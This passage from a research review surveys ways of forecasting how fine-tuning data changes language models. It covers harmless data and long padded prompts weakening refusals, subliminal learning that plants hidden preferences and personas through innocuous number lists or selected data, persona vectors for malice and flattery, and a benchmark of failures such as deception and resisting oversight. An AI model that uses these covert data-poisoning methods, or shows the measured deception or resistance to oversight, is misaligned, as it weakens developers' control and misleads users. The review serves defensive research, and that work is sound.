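Chat training contributed much less on plain web text than on chat-like messages, so the kind of text in the prompt can reduce its effect somewhat. But instruction data consists of questions and helpful answers, the kind of text on which its contribution was high.

### Similarity to harmful answers

The examples selected by He et al. suggest a third cause, that some harmless data pushes the weights in the same direction as harmful data. If so, the two should have similar gradients. The cosine similarity with the gradients of harmful data averaged 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school maths and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples.

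These figures explain only part of the effect. The negative cosine implies that a training step on random examples should make harmful answers slightly less likely, but training on them raised the rate from zero to 13%. Lists and school maths weakened refusals about equally, although lists had the higher cosine. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by gradient similarity to harmful answers alone, training on the lowest-ranked examples led to harmful answers 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the highest-ranked. The ranking identified the more damaging examples only after they also accounted for similarity to refusals.

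Guo and colleagues tested the explanation by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The model then gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. When the examples were chosen using a second measure of conflict, the rate was 66.7%. Gradient similarity therefore seems to affect how much damage training does, but harmless data can do a lot of damage without it.

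A prompt would reproduce this cause only if demonstrations acted like gradient steps. Jiao, Gao and colleagues found that they do so mainly when the examples and the question are of the same kind. A request for party games and a request for help with fraud can share a format, but safety training has taught the model to treat them differently. To check whether harmless examples weaken refusals in a prompt, one could add them one at a time and record how each changes the probability of a refusal.

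### A habit of complying

The remaining explanation is that a model might learn to comply in general, because every example in an instruction dataset shows an assistant doing what the user asked. Of the explanations, this is the one a prompt seems most able to reproduce. Wang, Hu and colleagues showed that training a model to answer harmless questions it had at first refused can also lead it to comply with harmful requests.

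Ordinary data gives a model few chances to learn to overcome its refusals, because chat models rarely refuse ordinary questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selected as most damaging. Training on those examples raised its average harmfulness on one benchmark to 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on plain Alpaca data. Overcoming earlier refusals can hardly explain that difference.

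Dai and Patel tested the idea in prompts. Researchers already knew that many harmful demonstrations can weaken refusals, and they wanted to know whether harmless ones add to the effect. They put both kinds into earlier turns of a conversation, taking the harmless requests from a general chat dataset, and followed them with one of 1,404 harmful requests. Then they fitted

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

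where H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of harmless ones. If demonstrations teach a general habit of complying, β₂ should be positive. In the last column, the fitted β₂ gives the factor by which 31 harmless demonstrations would multiply the odds of complying.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
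| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Llama, this would lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 35%. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless conversations remind Llama and Gemma of their usual helpful and harmless persona. The value for OLMo does not differ significantly from zero. GPT-OSS moved slightly in the direction expected from a habit of complying, but the evidence is marginal (p = 0.011), and the test treats repeated answers to the same requests as independent.

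An earlier version of OLMo, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, behaved differently. Its β₂ was +0.092, which means 31 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of complying by 38%. Preference training removed the effect. Harmless demonstrations can therefore weaken refusals in some models, but most chat models that developers fine-tune have already had preference training.

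All these estimates come from prompts that also contained 8 to 32 harmful demonstrations. They measure how harmless examples change a model's response to harmful ones, whereas a forecaster would put only the harmless dataset in the prompt. Without harmful demonstrations, a model that already refuses nearly everything can hardly refuse more often, so the most likely forecast for Llama or Gemma is no visible change.

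### Long prompts and alignment by demonstration

Prompt length alone can also affect refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful multi-step tasks that required software tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the padding grew, while GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

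Confusion probably explains some of this. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of its refusals. This is another reason to compare a forecast made with a long prompt to results from a control prompt of the same length.

*LongSafety* (2025) used readable text instead of random tokens. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew longer. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. But the passages were chosen for their relevance to each request's risky subject, so the results are weak evidence of how recipes or maths problems would affect safety.

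Research on alignment by demonstrations alone, such as Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues' 2023 work on base models, tests whether examples in a prompt can give a model the behavior that chat training normally provides. Success would not show that harmless examples can remove this behavior from a model that already has it.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The closest available comparison is for Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both the prompting and the training experiments. It is a rough comparison because the datasets and test requests differed. In Dai and Patel's prompts, harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to refuse. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, LoRA training on 100 harmless examples also slightly increased its refusals, but training all its weights on 100 examples eliminated most of them. Prompting therefore matched the direction of change for LoRA but not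 for full-weight training.

A proper test would prompt and fine-tune the same model with the same harmless dataset, then test both on the same harmful requests. It should include LoRA and full fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates, with several runs of each. He and colleagues' random examples and their list versions would be good datasets to compare because training on them gave such different results. A prompt forecast that showed the same difference would at least rank the two correctly.

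Such a test would also need roughly 2,300 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as the one in Qwen3-14B, from 40.75% to 44.85%. The probability that an answer opens with a refusal is a more sensitive measure, because it can change well before any answer does. But it would have to be read alongside the full answers, since Llama could change its opening and still refuse.

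## Hidden signals in data, and forecasts from activations

A model can pick up a preference from fine-tuning data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers generated by another model with that preference. People reading such lists find nothing suspicious, and putting the lists in a prompt does not seem to reveal the preference either. Researchers have therefore looked for the signal in the untuned model's probabilities and activations. Their methods often predict the direction of a change but rarely its size, and most can detect only a trait that someone has already named.

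### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The experiment uses two copies of the same model. The first, the teacher, gets a system prompt such as "You love cats" and continues short lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. The student names cats as its favorite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

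*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding for Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differs for some animals.

The best-supported explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like one:

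v = average activations with the prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

This vector makes the model favor cats, and as a side effect it slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that learns to add a similar vector gets better at predicting those numbers, and the vector also affects the student's answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, students trained on those lists showed almost no preference for cats.

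This also explains why a reader finds no sign of cats in the numbers. The numbers are connected to cats only through one model's internal quirks. A different model represents cats differently, so transfer is much weaker when the teacher and student are different models.

Visible signals are harder to rule out in ordinary prose. Andrew Draganov and colleagues had teacher models that favored a subject such as Ronald Reagan answer everyday instructions, then filtered out any answer that hinted at the subject. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues explained subliminal learning to GPT-4o and asked it to look for pro-Reagan signals in data of this kind. It detected none, and neither did a keyword search. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference in such data, which people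 and language models can often identify by reading it.

### Showing the lists to a model

Cloud's group also put number lists in a model's prompt and reported that this did not transmit the preference. This is the closest thing to a prompt-based forecast of subliminal learning, and it did not predict the effect.

More recently, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini try to work out the hidden instruction behind number datasets. They gave it examples from the datasets, along with its earlier guesses and their scores, and had it propose system prompts that would fit the data better. None of its 20 attempts named the right animal. One guess described a strict solver of number puzzles. This is weaker evidence about prompt forecasts because GPT-5.4-mini had not written the numbers and had to guess the instruction instead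 of answering questions about animals.

### Logit-linear selection

If a system prompt can leave a trace in a model's output, existing data might contain similar traces by chance. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use this idea to build datasets that teach a chosen behavior without showing it. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt s that describes the behavior. For a question p and a response r, the score is

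Δ(p, r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

which is positive if the system prompt makes the response more likely. They mostly use preference data, in which each question has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. The score for a pair is then Δ(p, r⁺) − Δ(p, r⁻).

Suppose a system prompt about loving owls raises the probability of the preferred response from 0.010 to 0.012 and lowers the probability of the rejected response from 0.020 to 0.019. The pair's score is log 1.2 − log 0.95 = 0.23, even if neither response mentions owls. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a model on them without the system prompt.

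The trained model then tends to behave as if it had the prompt. For example, when data was selected using a prompt to answer in Spanish, a model trained on it learned to answer in Spanish, even though the data contained no Spanish. Aden-Ali and colleagues also trained models to prefer an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects carried over to models from other families.

The explanation rests on an approximation. Aden-Ali and colleagues suppose that a model's log probabilities can be written as the dot product of two vectors,

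log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

where φ depends only on the system prompt and ψ only on the question and response. Earlier measurements on language models support this, with vectors of about 10,000 numbers capturing much of the structure. Writing ∅ for an empty system prompt, the score becomes

Δ(p, r) ≈ ψ(p, r) · (φ(s) − φ(∅))

So the score measures how far an example points in the direction of the behavior. In lecture notes on the method, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that training leaves ψ almost unchanged and mainly moves φ(∅) toward the sum of the examples' ψ vectors. If that sum points toward φ(s), the model with an empty system prompt comes to resemble the model with s.

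This links prompts to training more directly than the regression proofs do, because it concerns the probabilities of whole responses. But it holds only if the ψ vectors stay fixed, much as prompting and training agreed in regression only while the network's features stayed fixed.

The argument also suggests why a prompt might miss what training picks up. Suppose each example's vector has length 1 and a component of only 0.01 toward loving owls, while the rest of it points in a random direction. The random parts mostly cancel when the vectors are added, and the small components do not. For n examples, the cosine between the sum and the owl direction is about

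0.01n / √((0.01n)² + n)

This is 0.06 for 32 examples and 0.71 for 10,000. If demonstrations added up the way training examples do, a typical prompt would show almost no trace of a preference that dominates the full dataset. Real examples share a topic and a format, so their other parts would not cancel this completely. Aden-Ali and colleagues give this as a reason their method may work less well on ordinary prompt-and-response data than on preference pairs, whose differences are more varied.

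A developer could turn the score into a forecast by averaging it over a candidate dataset for each of several system prompts, such as one that asks for dishonesty and one that asks for hostility. This would use the whole dataset and require no training, but it would miss any behavior the developer had not thought to describe.

### Recovering the prompt from the data

Hu and colleagues try to remove that limitation by searching for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a teacher with system prompt s* wrote the responses, the untuned model's expected loss under another prompt s is

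loss(s) = constant + KL(s*, s)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's response probabilities differ between the two prompts. It is zero if those probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt fits the data better than the original, and under mild conditions no other prompt fits as well.

Searching through all possible texts is impractical, so the SALVE method works in two stages. With the model's weights frozen, it first uses gradient descent to find a soft prompt, a set of input vectors that need not correspond to any words. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words, building the text one sentence at a time and keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

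On number lists from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The untuned model named the animal 88% of the time with the recovered prompts, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 5% with the default one. The recovered prompts also reduced loss by about three quarters as much as the original prompts did. The lists therefore contained the information, and the untuned model could use it, but only after a search using thousands of examples and many gradient steps.

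This method searches for a short prompt that would have produced the data, then uses that prompt to predict behavior. The usual prompt forecast puts the data itself in the prompt. The method should work best when such a short prompt exists, and it was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt.

SALVE can also raise false alarms. It recovered the teacher's preference from some datasets that had no effect on a student under the standard training method. Hu and colleagues then changed the method, for example by updating only the embedding matrix (which converts tokens into vectors), and some models that had seemed immune acquired the preference. Whether an alarm is false can therefore depend on the training method.

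### Is subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA?

Most subliminal-learning experiments on open models use LoRA, whose small added matrices, A and B, change a weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 66,000.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. The paper concludes that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA's settings. If so, it would be a minor concern for developers who train all the weights.

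Feng and colleagues dispute this. The earlier comparison used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need higher rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 model named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned model did so only 3% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

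At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800, so repetition did not make up for having fewer lists. Penalties that keep the weight changes small also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favor simple changes to the model, and that loving cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them.

The 500,000-list result shows that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size has little effect. The preference rates in the newer study are also closer to upper limits than to typical results, because for each rank it reports results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while keeping the model's text coherent.

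The earlier study's other main finding, which matters just as much for forecasting, is that a learned preference can depend on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Like the personas hidden behind a trigger, this preference is easy to miss if the test leaves out the right context.

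The type of question can also hide the effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

The rates of 3% and 87% came from the same untuned model and dataset, so a single prompt forecast could not match both.

### Averaging a dataset's activations

Wang and colleagues published a method in February 2026 that avoids both the limits of a prompt and the need to guess a system prompt. It runs the untuned model on each training example and averages the activations at the last token. For layer l and n examples, the average is

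h̄⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The researchers call this the dataset's feature signature. They then ask the untuned model a test question and add the signature to its activations a⁽ˡ⁾ at every layer as it answers:

ã⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + α h̄⁽ˡ⁾

Here α is the strength of the addition and is unrelated to LoRA's α. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behavior.

They tested it on four datasets with hidden preferences. The panda data consisted of number lists, and the other three of filtered answers to ordinary instructions. These are the percentages of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for a favorite animal, leader or place:

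| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast | Actual change | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The panda and UK forecasts were fairly close. For Reagan, the method predicted only a seventh of the rise, and for New York it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply.

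The forecast changes all lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. The method therefore gives almost no information about the size of a change. It ranked the four datasets correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 24, but its forecasts for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points.

The New York result may reflect the test more than the method. Training on comparable data without the hidden preference also reduced the rate, to 0.8%, so the hidden signal probably did not cause the collapse. Wang and colleagues counted a target if it appeared anywhere in the model's reasoning before its answer. Training on short answers may have made the model reason less and so mention fewer cities. Whatever the cause, the method missed the drop, forecasting little change from the data without the hidden preference.

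On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method again predicted too small a rise for pandas, to 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

Adding a random vector instead of the signature lowered the panda rate to 1.7%. Not every disturbance raises the rate, then, which is evidence that the signature carries real information. The signature also requires little data. At a strength of 1, averaging four examples from the Reagan dataset raised the forecast from 9.4% to 15.6%, and averaging 256 raised it to 16.6%.

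That is hard to reconcile with the idea that thousands of examples each have a tiny, independent effect. It suggests that almost every Reagan example contains some of the signal, perhaps the traces of meaning that later readers found in data of this kind. If so, the method might do worse on a dataset where only a few examples carry the preference. The researchers acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it to future work.

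### Forecasts of unsafe behavior

Wang and colleagues also used the method to forecast the loss of refusals in Qwen3-14B, whose rate of unsafe answers was 40.75% before training.

| Training data | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 41.85 | 47.25 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.85 | 52.10 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 |
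| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 |

The method correctly predicted a rise in all four cases, but a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have done the same. The first rise is also small enough to be sampling error. The forecast for insecure code was very close, but the method ranked the datasets mostly in the wrong order. It rated both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, but the reverse was true after training. The Spearman correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes is −0.6, although four cases are too few to show that the method generally ranks datasets badly.

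One possible reason is that each instruction dataset had 100 examples, while each code dataset had 6,000. The signature is an average, so repeating every example sixty times would not change it, and it cannot reflect how much training the model will get. The method did correctly rank the two instruction datasets, which were the same size.

The main advantage of forecasting is speed. On one A100 graphics processor, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning and testing the model. The New York forecast took 459 seconds, compared with 1,708. The difference was larger for Gemma-3-12B, where the panda forecast took 708 seconds, compared with 7,371 for fine-tuning and testing.

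### The choice of strength

The forecasts depend heavily on α, and the method doesn't specify how to set it. The signature has little effect when α is low, and the model produces repetitive nonsense when it is high. With the signature from 32 Reagan examples, the rate was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3.

Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and "select the best result as our prediction". In their appendix, the rule is to take the largest strength at which the model still writes coherently and shows the behavior most strongly. If "best" instead meant closest to the outcome, the method would not be a forecast, because it would need the fine-tuned model's results. The safety results fit the appendix's rule. For the instructions with no safety content, they reported 52.1% at a strength of 2, although a strength of 1 would have given 46.9%, much closer to the true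 44.85%.

A developer could follow the second rule before training, but choosing the setting at which a behavior is strongest biases the forecast toward a rise. The method would therefore struggle to predict a fall like the one for New York. The method also replaces any forecast too close to the original rate with zero, using a threshold that varies between models and tasks. A fairer test would fix the strength and the threshold on some datasets and apply them to others.

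It is also unclear what the signature does. For the instructions that included safety topics, adding it at a strength of 2 raised the unsafe rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it at the same strength raised the rate to 48%. If the signature pointed toward what the data teaches, subtracting it should have had roughly the opposite effect. Here the signature seems to have weakened the model's refusals mainly by disrupting them. Subtracting the signature of the other instruction dataset left the rate about the same or lowered it, so this objection doesn't apply to every dataset.

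Part of the problem may be that the signature is a plain average. Suppose activations have two components, and the averages are (10, 0.2) for a dataset with a hidden preference and (10, 0) for a similar one without it, so only the 0.2 reflects the preference. Increasing α to make the preference visible also multiplies the 10, which reflects things like the format of the text, and this could break the model's output before the preference shows. Subtracting the second average from the first would leave (0, 0.2), which a forecaster could amplify safely.

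### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are differences of this kind. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to make one. A researcher writes one set of instructions that brings out a trait, such as malice, and another that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behavior. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

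v = h̄(with the trait) − h̄(without the trait)

Adding v to the model's activations makes it express the trait more strongly.

To score a dataset before training, Chen's group compared each training response yᵢ with the response yᵢ′ that the untuned model would give to the same prompt xᵢ:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v / ‖v‖

Here a is the average activation over a response. If v points along the first axis, and the averages are (3, 5) for the training responses and (1, 5) for the model's own, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Without this subtraction, a dataset of sensible answers about crime might look malicious because of its subject.

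Chen's group found that datasets with higher scores for malice, flattery or making up facts generally produced models that showed more of that trait after fine-tuning. Many of the datasets displayed the trait or some other flaw openly, so this was an easier task than finding a love of pandas in lists of numbers. The result is also more useful than the one from averaging, because it comes from many datasets and doesn't depend on choosing a strength. The score depends on how the dataset's responses differ from what the model would have said anyway, whereas the distance measure that Li and colleagues used for harmful advice can ignore the responses.

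The vectors seem to be stable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them throughout OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and found that they appeared within the first 0.22% of training. Even these early vectors could steer the finished chat model. But different ways of eliciting a trait produced vectors that captured different aspects of it, so a dataset's score may depend partly on how the researcher wrote the instructions.

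Blank and colleagues tested a related forecast for number lists. They added each teacher's vector to the untuned model's activations and recorded how often the model then named the teacher's animal. Across 16 animals, this frequency predicted fairly well which preferences a student would acquire, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for four animals, including rabbits and frogs, had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer. The peacock vector did have an effect, but the preference did not transfer after two passes over the data but did after ten.

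This forecast requires the teacher's system prompt, which a developer who has only the data would not know. It can also miss changes in related traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of saying green more than its probability of saying emerald. In 75% of cases, at least one other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. By chance, this would happen in 97% of cases, so the teacher's trait does have an advantage, but a test for that trait alone would often miss the largest change.

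Teacher vectors can predict some of these indirect effects. When Zhao and Zhong added the vectors to the untuned model, the correlation between the resulting changes in its answers and the effects of training was 0.80 for colors but only 0.35 for trees.

Finding a trait that nobody has named is harder. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The copies learn different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait should change their weights in much the same way. The method amplifies the most consistent direction of change until the model starts talking about the trait. In the paper's tests, models brought up the teacher's favorite animal in answers to unrelated questions. A developer has to train several models first, so the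 method could reveal the trait before a later, larger run but not before the initial ones.

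## Asking or training a model to make the forecast

Plain prompt forecasts often fail on questions far from the training data, so researchers have tried training models to make better prompt forecasts, asking models to judge datasets directly, and testing datasets on smaller models first. The most accurate methods learn from the results of earlier fine-tuning runs. But when the dataset is small, fine-tuning the real model on it can be cheaper and more reliable than forecasting the result.

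### Training a model to imitate its fine-tuned self

Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to improve the plain prompt forecast by training. They wanted a model with samples of a dataset in its prompt to answer the way it would after fine-tuning on that dataset. One training step works as follows.

1. Choose a dataset and a different subject for the test question, such as slightly harmful career advice and a question about money.
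2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the career advice and ask it, with an empty prompt, how much to invest. Suppose it recommends putting everything into the stock market. That answer becomes the target.
3. Put random samples of the career advice in the original model's prompt and ask the same question. The model might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. Change the original model's weights so that the target answer becomes more likely after this prompt.

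If φ stands for the forecaster's weights and y* for the fine-tuned copy's answer, each step lowers

−log p(y* | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; φ)

This reverses context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it did with one.

The researchers used 100 areas of advice, such as careers, education and finance, each with a dataset and a set of questions. They trained the forecaster on the 2,500 pairs in which the dataset and the questions both came from the first 50 areas. They tested it on the other 7,500 pairs, in which the dataset, the subject of the questions or both were new. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far the forecaster's scores typically were from those of the fine-tuned models.

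They compared the forecaster with an untrained model given the same prompts, which is the plain prompt forecast, and with two shortcuts. The first shortcut predicts a model's score using the score of a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, on the same questions. The second uses the same model's score on different questions. Suppose a model fine-tuned on bad career advice scores 60 on questions about money and 20 on questions about cooking, while one fine-tuned on bad education advice scores 50 and 10. Using the education model's scores to predict the career model's would be wrong by 10 points on both topics, even though this ignores the career data. Using the career model's score on money to predict its score on cooking would be wrong by 40. A forecaster has to beat both shortcuts to show that it uses the dataset as well as the question.

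With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the trained forecaster did so and also beat the plain prompt forecast, whether the dataset, the questions or both were new. Only the real fine-tuned answers did better. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the forecaster lost to both shortcuts. But the choice of dataset made almost no difference to how this model behaved after fine-tuning, so there was very little to forecast, and the failure is weak evidence about the method.

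The success is also limited evidence for the method, because all the datasets contained the same kind of bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who had seen a few examples could guess that bad advice in one field leads to bad advice in others. They therefore tried a second set of datasets about harmless preferences, such as how to apologize or how many books to read in a year. The method did well on these with a 14-billion-parameter model, but some of the links were still easy to guess. For example, a model trained to say that its dream job is artist might also say that it handles stress through creative activities.

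One example used the German names of cities, which had no effect on a persona in Berczi's prompts. The researchers asked a small Qwen3 model which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive.

| Model | Suffers most | Too aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the city names | Poland | Germany |
| Plain prompt forecast | Ukraine | Russia |
| Trained forecaster | Belgium | Montenegro |

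Training moved the forecast away from the plain prompt's answers but not toward the right ones.

The researchers wanted to test more cases of this kind, including nine from Betley's work on weird generalization. They also built datasets around historical figures, broad personas and reversed facts. But fine-tuning models with up to 14 billion parameters did not produce the surprising effects, so there was nothing to forecast. The researchers suspect the models were too small. The method has therefore improved on plain prompting only for side effects a person might have predicted.

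### Asking for a probability

A simpler method is to show a model the data and ask what training on it would do. Chen and colleagues tested this with AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as deception and resisting oversight. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 flawed answers in a single field, such as overconfident predictions about finance. Six contain only correct answers, and the other 16 consist of real instruction data, most with flawed examples mixed in.

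To measure each type of failure, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In one question, a user asks whether it is smart to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises the idea. A model answers every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning, and they record how often it picks the misaligned answer.

A statistically significant rise counts as a failure only if it is larger than

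μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after fine-tuning the same model on the six harmless datasets. The researchers set K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would count as failures. If harmless training raises the rate of deceptive answers by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 3, the rise must exceed 2.5 points. For very stable models the threshold is close to zero, so some failures are tiny. Among the positive cases from datasets with flawed data, 15% involved a rise of less than one point.

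The test used the five most capable models and nine datasets that the trained forecasters had not learned from. The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model due for fine-tuning, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models that read 100 examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How common the type of failure is, with no other information | 0.713 |
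| Frontier models also shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| A frontier model given four signals | 0.785 |
| A fitted formula using the same four signals | 0.801 |

The best of the 17 frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.653. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. Two models did best when shown 100 examples from the data and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

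The low score for self-forecasts is discouraging, because one might expect a model to have information about itself that other models lack. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 and other models trained to predict their own answers were more accurate than different models trained on the same answers, though only on simple tasks. But the models due for fine-tuning in this benchmark were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so they may have been worse at forecasting in general.

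None of these results measures the accuracy of forecasts from plain prompting. The benchmark would suit such a test well because it already has the outcomes.

### The four signals

The most accurate method combines four numbers.

- F is how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, which used weaker models and other datasets.
- C is how coherently the data pushes a model toward this type of failure. To get it, GPT-5 samples the dataset and writes a short report on any bad patterns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the report into a score.
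- S is the dataset's highest C score for any type of failure. It indicates how broadly the data might corrupt a model.
- R is how often the untuned model already picks the misaligned answer.

Chen and colleagues rescaled each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted the formula to 2,336 earlier cases:

log-odds of failure = −1.97 + 0.96F − 0.50C + 2.40S − 0.19R

When all four signals are average, the probability of failure is 12%. If C and S are both one standard deviation higher, the log-odds rise to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. C and S are so closely correlated (0.97) that a lower weight on one can be offset by a higher weight on the other, and removing C leaves the accuracy about the same. The negative weight on C therefore doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes it less likely.

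F alone beat every frontier model that read the data, because some types of failure are much more common than others. But F is the same for all datasets, so it can't help a developer choose between them. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same type of failure, F scored exactly 0.5. Adding R raised this to 0.70, and adding the scores from reading the data raised it to 0.79. The 0.79 is the most relevant figure for screening datasets, and it suggests that the method would be useful for this.

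The formula is less useful for choosing between models. In comparisons within a single dataset, reading the data added nothing, because C and S do not depend on the model. R does, but it made only a small difference. The formula therefore mainly estimates how dangerous a dataset is to models in general. A prompt forecast might help distinguish between models, because it depends on how a particular model reacts to the data. The change in a model's multiple-choice answers when the prompt contains examples could be a fifth signal, though nobody has tried it.

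Part of the formula's value also comes from turning the signals into well-calibrated probabilities. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The model's probabilities were less accurate than predicting the base rate for every case.

Training a language model on the task worked less well. An open model called Inkling improved from 0.553 to 0.682 when Chen and colleagues trained it on earlier outcomes. Training it on its own successful reasoning gave only 0.542. This may be because the untrained model rarely predicted failures correctly, so only 12% of its successful reasoning was about cases in which one occurred.

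### Multiple-choice answers and real conversations

A model that picks a bad answer from a list will not necessarily write one. Chen and colleagues looked into this by using their forecasts to clean a dataset of 1,000 ordinary conversations. They had a model remove the conversations that seemed to contribute to a predicted failure, then fine-tuned several models on the rest.

On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data raised misaligned answers less than training on the full dataset in all four models of the main comparison, but most of the differences were small. In GPT-4.1, the average rise was 1.17 points with filtering and 1.28 without. Removing the same number of conversations at random worked better than filtering, with a rise of 0.73 points. In Qwen3.5-4B, the filter clearly helped, cutting the rise from 2.05 points to 0.92, while random removal increased it to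 4.08.

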